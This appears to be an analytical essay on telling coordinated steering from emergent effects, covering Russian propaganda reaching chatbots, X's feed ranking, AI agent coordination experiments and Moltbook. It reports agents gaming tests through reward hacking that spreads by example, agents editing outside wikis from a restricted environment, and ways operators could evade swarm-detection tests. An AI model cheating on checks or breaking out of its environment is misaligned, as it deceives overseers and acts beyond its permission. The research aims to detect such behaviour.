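In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) describes a case where flooding and a gap in coverage worked together. Russian state media claimed that a Russian strike in January 2025 had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. The instructor did not exist, so no earlier coverage could contradict the story, and several chatbots repeated it. Whoever invented the story both created the gap and filled it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some gaps may be artificial.

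An experiment could measure how much flooding and gaps each contribute. Researchers would connect a chatbot to a private copy of the web, invent many harmless false claims, and decide at random how many pages repeat each claim and whether any reliable page contradicts it. The share of answers that repeat the claim might look like this:

| | One page makes the claim | Hundreds of pages make it |
|---|---|---|
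| Reliable pages contradict it | 1% | 3% |
| No reliable page covers it | 2% | 30% |

In these invented results, flooding raises the rate of false answers by 2 percentage points where reliable coverage exists and by 28 where it doesn't. Either removing the flood or filling the gap would prevent nearly all of the false answers, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause. Gaps aren't the whole explanation, because hundreds of pages produce more false answers than a single page does, and flooding depends on gaps, because reliable pages reduce its effect.

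Such an experiment would not show what anyone intended. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez rely partly on John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow and told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This is good evidence that some propagandists aim to influence AI, but weaker evidence about the people who run the Pravda network. They may also want to rank well in search engines or impress whoever pays them, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Stronger evidence would be that the operators checked chatbots' answers and shifted their output toward the topics where it had influenced those answers.

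There is even less evidence that the network made a difference. It doesn't write its own stories, so chatbots can find the same claims elsewhere. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network's sites but still repeated the false stories and cited other propaganda sites instead. The network may never have been necessary, or it may already have helped spread the stories to those sites.

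False stories can also enter a model during training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, contains material from the network and from other Russian and Chinese propaganda outlets. In some cases, a major open-weights model could reproduce such material almost word for word when prompted. This shows the text reached the model, but not that it changes answers to ordinary questions. Measuring that effect would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the propaganda and one without.

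### A sudden rise in Elon Musk's audience

On July 13, 2024, Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts then rose by 138%, compared with 57% for other prominent political accounts. They suspected that X had changed its ranking system to favour its owner.

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study that used *structural-break analysis*, which looks for a date on which the usual level of a series changes. The study's method was CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". A simple version adds up how far each day's figure lies above or below the average. Suppose an account gets 10, 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20 thousand views on six successive days, an average of 13.3 thousand. The running total falls to −13.3 thousand by the fourth day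 and then climbs back to zero. The break lies at the turning point, between the fourth and fifth days. For Musk's account, the break coincided with the endorsement.

To find out whether the rise was special to Musk, they compared it with the rise for the other accounts, a method called *difference-in-differences*. This removes whatever affected all the accounts equally, such as extra traffic to X after the shooting. Dividing one rise by the other gives the relative increase:

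| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 2.38/1.57 = 1.52 |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 3.38/2.52 = 1.34 |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 2.86/2.30 = 1.24 |

Musk's views were therefore about 1.5 times as high as they would have been if they had grown like everyone else's. Iyer also reports a raw boost of about 6.4 million views, but raw numbers can mislead because Musk started with a much larger audience. If one account has 5 million views per post, another has 500,000 and both grow by 57%, the larger one gains about 2.6 million more views than the smaller one without any special treatment.

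The more serious problem is that the comparison can't remove an influence that affected Musk more than the others. Many people were following the news about Trump that day, and Musk, the owner of X, had just endorsed him. That alone could have made them more interested in Musk's posts. Their interest may have lasted, because Musk went on to donate more than $100 million to a pro-Trump group and interviewed Trump on X. Separate events also affected the comparison accounts. Kamala Harris, whose account was among them, became the likely Democratic nominee within days of Joe Biden's withdrawal on July 21.

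Likes per view rose by roughly 20% for Musk and 46% for the other accounts, so Musk's additional viewers seem to have been less enthusiastic. This is weak evidence, because we would expect it both if X had begun showing his posts to people with little interest in them and if the news had drawn in curious people who didn't support him.

Graham and Andrejevic also compared five accounts from each party. They found a break on July 14, when views of the Republican accounts rose by about 950,000 relative to the Democratic ones, but they found no partisan difference in retweets. Iyer finds this evidence of bias less compelling than the evidence about Musk's own account. He quotes Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher, who said it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm". Outsiders could resolve much of this with X's internal record of changes to its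 ranking code, but they don't have it.

The evidence about an earlier episode is stronger. In February 2023, Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost the reach of his posts after one about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar post by President Biden. Musk denied it, but Graham and Andrejevic think a picture he posted seemed to confirm it. That same month, Milli, Carroll and colleagues were collecting two timelines from each of 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). One timeline contained the ten posts the platform's ranking system put first, and the other contained the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed.

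Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones, a gain of 1,236. The next most amplified account gained 144. Both timelines came from the same users at the same time, so differences between users or between days can't explain the gap. The ranking system clearly gave Musk more exposure. But Milli and colleagues could not tell whether engineers had added a special boost or the system had simply predicted that users would react to Musk's posts.

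### What random assignment adds

Random assignment breaks the link between what people see and what they already believe. In the earlier example, suppose a coin toss had decided which users saw the campaign. Both groups would have contained about 500 supporters and 500 others, and about 25% of each group would have posted the slogan. The false effect would have disappeared, even though nobody had recorded who the supporters were.

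Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this method with 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023. They paid each participant to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, chosen at random. Because 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as that of turning it off. The figures are changes in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their old feed:

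| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of turning the algorithm on had p-values below 0.03, and none of the effects of turning it off came close to significance. To limit false positives, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

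Turning the algorithm on probably has a different effect from turning it off because users who turn it off still follow the accounts it helped them find. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds later contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched.

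Outcomes after an influence stops are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if it had never existed. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. This may only show that the effect of ranking outlasts the ranking, though many people took it as evidence that ranking has no political effect. The same caution applies to the chatbots that kept repeating the Pravda network's stories after they stopped citing it.

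Gauthier and colleagues did not randomise which feed people were using before the experiment. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm, and adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics can't rule this out. The estimates for turning the algorithm on depend on only about 1,200 people. The experiment took place a year before Musk's endorsement, so it can't confirm or refute a boost in July 2024.

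Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds also miss influences that reach everyone. If a ranking system rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, which will also appear in chronological feeds. Both groups then see more anger, so comparing them doesn't reveal the increase. Milli and colleagues make this point about the experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

Researchers can study a change to the whole platform by simulating it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to chronological feeds. In its model, engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly across the accounts that users already follow. This result depends on the assumption that a chronological feed shows users only those leading accounts that they have already reposted.

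### Aimed at politics or at attention

Gauthier and colleagues provide good evidence that some users' opinions would have been different without X's feed. They did not test whether anyone at X wanted those opinions to change. The obvious alternative is that the company wanted people to spend more time on the site, and the political shift was a by-product.

According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's system ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it. Posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feeds. In the timelines that Milli and colleagues collected, 62% of the political posts selected by the system expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timelines. Yet users said they valued the system's political posts less than the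 chronological ones. A system optimized for engagement could easily produce this combination, because people react to posts they would rather not see.

The tilt is also older than Musk's ownership. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes an experiment in which Twitter kept a random group of nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking system amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Musk can't have caused that tilt, but he could have kept or strengthened it later.

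Some evidence points the other way. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which had users spend a week with each kind of timeline, reports that the algorithm showed them less news and may have made the news they saw more politically moderate. This need not conflict with the findings of Gauthier and colleagues, who counted all posts, not just news. In their data, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, so a feed can contain more moderate news and still be more partisan overall.

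Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, examined why the timelines from February 2023 were tilted. The ranking system gave right-leaning accounts more exposure than others, but those accounts also posted more agitating content, which made up 30% of their posts on average, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had replied to or reposted 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected by chance, and 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half the number expected. Once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones.

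They conclude that the system probably rewarded these accounts for their behavior rather than their politics, but the evidence supports this less strongly than they suggest. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments, so part of the gap between left and right remained. Adjusting for Musk's attention could also hide deliberate steering. If someone had tried to promote Musk's politics by boosting the accounts he interacted with, the adjustment would have removed that effect.

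The ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023 had labels for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican and whether Musk had written a post. Efstratiou and colleagues think engineers probably used these labels for testing. A label that only measures how a change affects each party doesn't boost either one, but it would have let the company notice a political tilt. Knowingly leaving a tilt in place would be steering only if the company kept it for its political effect.

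X could test for such an aim by comparing conservative and liberal posts for which the system predicts equal engagement. If the conservative posts still rank higher, engagement can't explain the difference. The evidence would be even stronger if X kept favouring them when doing so reduced the time people spent on the site. A boost for Musk's own posts would be deliberate but might not be political, since the one in 2023 reportedly began with a post about football.

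## Coordination among AI agents without a coordinator

X's feed is one system run by one company. An *AI agent* is a language model running in a loop that lets it act, for example by posting, with little or no human input per action. Thousands of agents can behave alike for reasons that hardly apply to people. Suppose 200 of them post the same slogan in one afternoon. The likeness could have at least four sources, and a different change would remove each:

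| Source | Example | What would remove the likeness |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's instructions | An operator sends every agent the slogan | Cutting off the operator's messages |
| A goal given to each agent separately | Each agent has orders to help candidate A and hits on the same slogan | Changing the goal |
| The same underlying model | Unrelated people's agents comment on the same news and choose the same words | Using different models |
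| Learning from one another | Agents repeat a slogan they have read | Hiding the agents' posts from one another |

The first source involves an operator with a goal, and so does the second if one operator gave the agents their goal. The other two can produce the slogan without anyone wanting it to spread. Nobody outside a platform can make these changes to live accounts, but researchers can make them in experiments.

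### Copies of one model agree without trying

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement comes from the model alone. They asked 16 language models and 301 Americans to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Each model answered each question 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers. The *agreement rate* is the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. If a model says Paris 70% of the time, Tokyo 20% and Rome 10%, the rate is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, or 54%.

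| Instruction | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match an unseen partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from an unseen partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

With no reason to agree, copies of the same model agreed about four times as often as people did. Their rate of agreement ranged from 27% for one small model to 92% for another.

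Models could also coordinate without any contact. They answered "1" 6% of the time when asked to name any positive number, and 79% of the time when the aim was to match a partner's number. They had apparently worked out which number a partner would find obvious. Agents that coordinate this way would leave no messages for an investigator to find.

Given these rates, matching answers are much weaker evidence of deliberate coordination between copies of one model than between people. Suppose two accounts give the same answer to each of ten such questions. If we treat the questions as independent and use the average rates, accounts that are trying to match are about 13 million times as likely to do this as two unrelated people, but only about nine times as likely as two unrelated copies of one model.

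Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had language models discuss topics from climate change to music and found that their opinions tended to converge quickly. This came partly from a model's default stance on the topic, partly from a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contained, and partly from a pull toward the first speaker's view. Two agents that end a conversation in agreement may therefore have had little influence on each other.

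### A planted goal and improvised tactics

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated political campaign on a small social network of 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents were instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

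The ten campaign agents worked under one of three conditions. In the first, they had the goal but did not know who their teammates were. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five steps, where they reviewed how their posts had done and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then picked the five best strategies for everyone to follow.

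| Measure | Ordinary agents | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the text of their posts | 0.61–0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | – | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of possible links between teammates that formed | – | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | – | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

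Orlando and colleagues stress that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as planning together. This holds for the links between agents, but less so for the overlap in reposts, where knowing teammates produced less than half the gain that planning did.

The goal alone had a larger effect than either. Agents that did not know their teammates sent them 82% of their reposts, compared with the 18% (9/49) expected if they had chosen accounts at random. They could probably recognise one another, because at first only campaign agents knew the hashtag. This condition therefore combined a shared goal with some learning from one another.

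The experiment is small, with three runs per condition, and with ten campaign agents the network had little room to become denser. The reported significance tests compare hundreds of posts or pairs of agents, but posts or pairs from the same run are not independent. The ordinary agents are also an imperfect baseline for similarity, because half of them opposed the campaign.

The body of the paper says that the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix says that the prompt listing the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". This is a further problem for the main finding, because the difference between the first two conditions may come from those instructions as well as from the list.

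Even if the finding holds, only the tactics emerged. The researchers gave the agents their goal and chose the hashtag and the ten agents, just as an operator would. If a real operator did this and the hashtag spread as a result, that would be steering, even if the operator never suggested any tactics. The tactics may not have been new either. The agents proposed boosting successful posts and keeping to one message, familiar campaign methods that the model could have learned from its training data.

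### Conventions that no agent preferred

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) came closer to removing the common aim. In its naming game, two agents from a group of 24 met at random and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

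Every group settled on one letter, which took about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Each agent was trying to match its current partner, and the shared convention was a by-product of many such attempts.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a coin flip. By their third meeting, agents chose M about 56% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to their histories. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

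In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, different songs could win in different groups of listeners. Among AI agents, the same option may win in repeated reruns even though no agent individually prefers it and nobody has promoted it. This pattern would look like rigging to an analyst who had tested the agents only one at a time.

Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used a different letter from the rest. The share of planted agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents. A sudden switch in what agents say is therefore weak evidence of infiltration, and the size of a planted group does not reliably indicate its influence.

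### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Reward hacking* is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

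Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The shared instruction therefore explains the first-round cheating, which an observer might have mistaken for collusion.

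Contact through the record also made agents more likely to cheat. When Vaid planted one accepted cheat there, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% for another and from 17% to 58% for a third. The label "accepted" strengthened the effect, but agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. The example showed agents a method that worked and suggested that cheating was allowed.

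In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because Vaid assigned the neighbours, this difference could not come from agents seeking out others like themselves, which is the usual problem with such comparisons on social networks.

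How far the cheating spread depended on the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Most experiments used a single model, and all used programming problems, so they show that cheating can spread between agents but not how common this is elsewhere.

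Small differences in the wording of instructions can affect whether agents cooperate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with related tasks used the same file store without knowing it was shared. One model's agents coordinated through the store in 50 of 50 simulated worlds. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the agents coordinated in only 1 of 50. Someone could write such an instruction for other reasons and cause coordination without intending it.

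### Agents that found a wiki

AI agents have also coordinated outside the laboratory. Between May 24 and June 22, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions using public statistics. The agents discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside their restricted environment and, though nobody had asked them to cooperate, began leaving questions and answers for others with the same task.

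De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used the wikis' records to reconstruct what each agent could have seen before it wrote. Agents tended to choose pages, usernames and wording in proportion to how often each option appeared in front of them. If 20% of recent names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. For a choice between two forms of wording, A and B, De Marzo and colleagues fitted this rule:

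P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A already on the page. The "floors" μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities that an agent writes A or B out of habit, whatever the page contains. If both floors are 0.14, an agent writes A 14% of the time on a page with no A, 50% of the time on an evenly divided page and 86% of the time on a page with only A.

The two floors together averaged 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation and 0.09 for names coined on the wiki. This gives a rough way to separate the third source of likeness from the fourth, since habits come from the model and the rest appears to come from copying. De Marzo and colleagues warn that the first writer can set a coined term for everyone who arrives later.

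The estimates of copying may be too high, however. Agents on the same page usually had the same task, so the same prompt could have led them to the same words even if they had not read the page. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) analysed the wiki's request log, which records page requests but not what agents took from the pages. It found that 40% of newcomers who adopted a certain kind of marker had earlier requested other pages containing such markers, compared with 32% of those who did not adopt one. Lütje first interpreted this as transmission but withdrew the claim, because the choice of pages and the agents' shared habits could also explain the gap.

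A faulty null model can also produce false evidence of coordination. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether pairs of edits made to the same page close together in time came from different agents more often than chance predicts. The first version of the test gave a p-value of about 0.0005. But the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and no random shuffle could exceed that. After Murtuza corrected the mistake, the result reversed, and edits close in time came from the same agent more often than chance predicts. Although the original statistic was not evidence of cooperation, the agents' messages leave no doubt that they cooperated.

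### Forecasts of fabricated consensus

The wiki's agents were helping one another with a test. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns of agents that work together to deceive people. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

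Schroeder and colleagues mainly argue that a swarm of AI agents could make one operator's view look like the independent views of thousands of people. People partly judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, but agreement is good evidence only if those who agree reached their views separately. A swarm could post the same claim in many communities, in language suited to each, and readers might then repeat it sincerely. Older operations lacked the staff to tailor claims to so many communities. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of the tweets from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

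Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan live traffic for statistically unusual coordination, with outside audits. The software would look for hidden clusters of accounts and for shifts in which many accounts begin to tell the same story. An earlier version of their article, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), suggests tracking topics over time and looking for points where sentiment changes across many accounts at once. Defenders could test their detectors on simulated swarms. Schroeder and colleagues also want stronger proof of who or what is behind an account, with ways to remain anonymous. They concede that attackers could train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements, whose activity also comes in bursts.

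Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as conditional, so their article is mainly a forecast, but parts of it have already happened. Meta has removed fake accounts that used an AI model to write and post comments automatically, and *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on the messaging service Telegram, cites documented botnets powered by language models. The wiki shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves, though they were not trying to persuade anyone. There is weaker evidence that coordinated agents can shift a population's beliefs in a chosen direction. The evidence in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), for example, comes from simulations. None of these cases shows a swarm with all five features changing what real people think.

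### How the usual tests fare

Text similarity loses much of its value because AI increases both false alarms and missed operations. Unrelated agents running on one model may write alike, while an operator can ask for a thousand different wordings of one message. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of one model that were trying to differ still agreed 27% of the time, more often than people who were trying neither to agree nor to differ. Pairs of different models agreed only 9% of the time, less often than those people. An operator could therefore hide the similarity by mixing models. Software for detecting AI-written text offers limited help, since *TeleTwin* describes it as unreliable on short posts in several languages and many honest users write with AI.

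Timing similarly becomes weaker evidence of coordination. Agents do not need sleep or office hours, so an operator can give each one a plausible daily routine. Unrelated agents that monitor the same news source may all respond within seconds. A sudden change of behaviour by many accounts is also weaker evidence than it would be among people, because one operator may have sent a new instruction or a company may have updated the model that all the agents run on.

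Comparison with control accounts remains sound in principle and becomes more important, but ordinary people are the wrong controls for AI agents because even agents run by unrelated users would almost always look suspicious beside them. The control group needs to include agents that run on the same models and follow the same topics. Such accounts will be hard to find on a live platform, and some may belong to another undiscovered operation. Even with suitable controls, an operator who spreads the work thinly enough can prevent any test from reliably detecting the group.

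The compensation test still detects a feedback loop, but it is weaker evidence of who is behind it. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the size of the group and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that were given personalities and told to think about what others might do developed complementary roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. If other agents make up for a suspended account in this way, they may be following an operator's orders or each pursuing the same goal separately. Because coordinated agents can take on different roles, tests based on similarity can also miss them.

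Riedl shuffled the data in two ways to distinguish such roles from coincidence. One shuffle broke the link between an agent's identity and its guesses, and the other shifted each agent's guesses in time while keeping their order. Comparing the real data with both shuffled versions shows whether agents have stable roles and whether they respond together. Analysts could apply the same shuffles to data from accounts, but they could not tell from the result whether anyone had set the goal.

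AI agents weaken attribution through infrastructure less than other kinds of attribution. Agents need computing power and access to a model, and someone usually pays for both. The company that provides the model may have logs linking hundreds of accounts to one customer, although an operator who runs an open-weight model on private machines avoids this. Prompts can also be better evidence than investigators usually have about human participants, because they record an operator's instructions word for word.

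The last step, inferring the sponsor's purpose, becomes harder. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on the German wikis, so it is clear who ran the agents, but there is no sign that the company wanted them to edit a wiki. The experiments on cheating and shared files also show that a sentence in a prompt may produce coordinated behaviour that its writer neither intended nor foresaw. Investigators would therefore have to test what the prompt does as well as read it. This problem is especially visible on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents.

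### Independent copies as a null model

None of these studies sets out a standard null model for suspected campaigns by AI agents, but together their results suggest using independent copies of the same AI model, shown the same news. This is an inference, not an established method. A null model for people has to allow for shared news and interests, and one for agents must also allow for the AI model they run on.

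Suppose investigators suspect 200 accounts that appear to run on a known model. They could test the suspicion in four steps:

1. Collect the news and popular posts that the accounts could have seen before each of their own posts.
2. Give this material to 200 copies of the model, each with a plausible personality but no campaign goal and no access to the other copies' posts.
3. Measure how alike the copies are, using the same statistic as for the suspected accounts.
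4. Repeat the whole simulation 999 times and count how many groups of copies are at least as alike as the suspects.

If three of the 999 comparison groups are at least as extreme as the observed group, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. The test compares whole groups because the 19,900 pairs among 200 accounts are not independent.

Further versions of the simulation could then add the other sources of likeness. In this invented example, the suspected accounts have an average similarity of 0.71:

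| Comparison group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| People discussing the same news | 0.35 |
| Independent copies of the model | 0.60 |
| Copies that can read one another's posts | 0.72 |
| Independent copies that each have the campaign's goal | 0.85 |

The suspects look extraordinarily similar when compared with people, and still too similar when compared with independent copies. But copies that read one another would be about as similar even without any goal. A comparison with these copies has to simulate whole groups, because Ashery and colleagues found that a group can develop a bias that its members do not show in isolation.

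The experiment would not show who or what was responsible. A similarity of 0.71 would also fit a mixture in which only some accounts have the goal, or an operator who told every agent to vary its wording. Investigators would need a second measure that would differ between these explanations, such as whether the accounts keep promoting the candidate after news coverage has shifted to other topics.

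The simulation also depends on details outsiders seldom know. The accounts may run on several models, or on a version the company has since withdrawn. Their prompts matter even more, given that one sentence raised cheating from 6% to 44% in Vaid's experiment. Investigators should therefore try many plausible prompts and report the range of results. If some prompts make independent copies as similar to each other as the suspect accounts are, the evidence for coordination is weak.

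Running the simulation with the same news the agents saw can also hide steering. If an operator planted the story that all the agents responded to, the simulation would include it, and the response would look normal. Investigators could rerun the simulation without the story, but they would first have to suspect it.

An operator might also steer by changing the model itself. Brockers and colleagues found that training a model further on strongly opinionated statements shifted the position its conversations settled on. An operator could train a model this way and release 200 copies that share no instructions and have no contact with each other. The copies would pass the test perfectly, because they would be independent copies of the same model shown the same news.

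## Separating human direction from agents' own behaviour on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum modelled on Reddit. AI agents may post, comment and vote there, while people may only watch. Within days, accounts were debating whether they were conscious, announcing a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, publishing manifestos against humanity and discussing a secret language. Many observers took this for emergent machine behaviour, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

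*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) summarises the reasons security researchers soon found to doubt that the agents were acting on their own. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 people controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Another researcher traced several of the most famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

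### Regular gaps and irregular gaps

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate human direction from the agents' own behaviour. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule, known as its heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions at first told agents to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while one told to post by a person would do so at irregular times.

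The measure is the *coefficient of variation* (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the average gap. Suppose one account's gaps are 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours, and another's are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours. The standard deviations are about 0.14 and 5.8 hours, so the CoVs are about 0.04 and 1.4.

Li calculated the CoV for every account with at least five posts between January 27 and February 10:

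| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classifiable accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Leans autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Leans human | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts | None | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The headline figures of 15.3% and 54.8% therefore describe 9,838 of 55,932 accounts. The data also have gaps. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 posts from one token-trading scheme on February 9 alone, more than the 226,938 posts that Li calls a complete record.

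### Four busy accounts and six famous stories

Li's strongest evidence of common control comes from four accounts that wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments Li had collected by February 5, or 32%, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a new post, so a shared script seems more likely than unrelated bots that each react instantly. Their comments were more varied than an ordinary account's, which Li admits counts somewhat against a single operator.

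The 32% is a share of the comments collected. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) gathered 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days for *The Moltbook Files*, so the four accounts' share of everything posted may have been much smaller.

Li also looked for the first account to mention each of six topics that had made headlines, and compared how common each topic was before and after a shutdown of the site in early February:

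| Topic | Timing of the first account | Decline after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
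| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the six famous stories began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the first accounts had a classification, and clearly autonomous accounts (those with a CoV below 0.5) were rare. If we drew four classifiable accounts at random, there would be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was clearly autonomous and a 39% chance that at least three were irregular. An account's timing may therefore have had nothing to do with whether it started a famous story.

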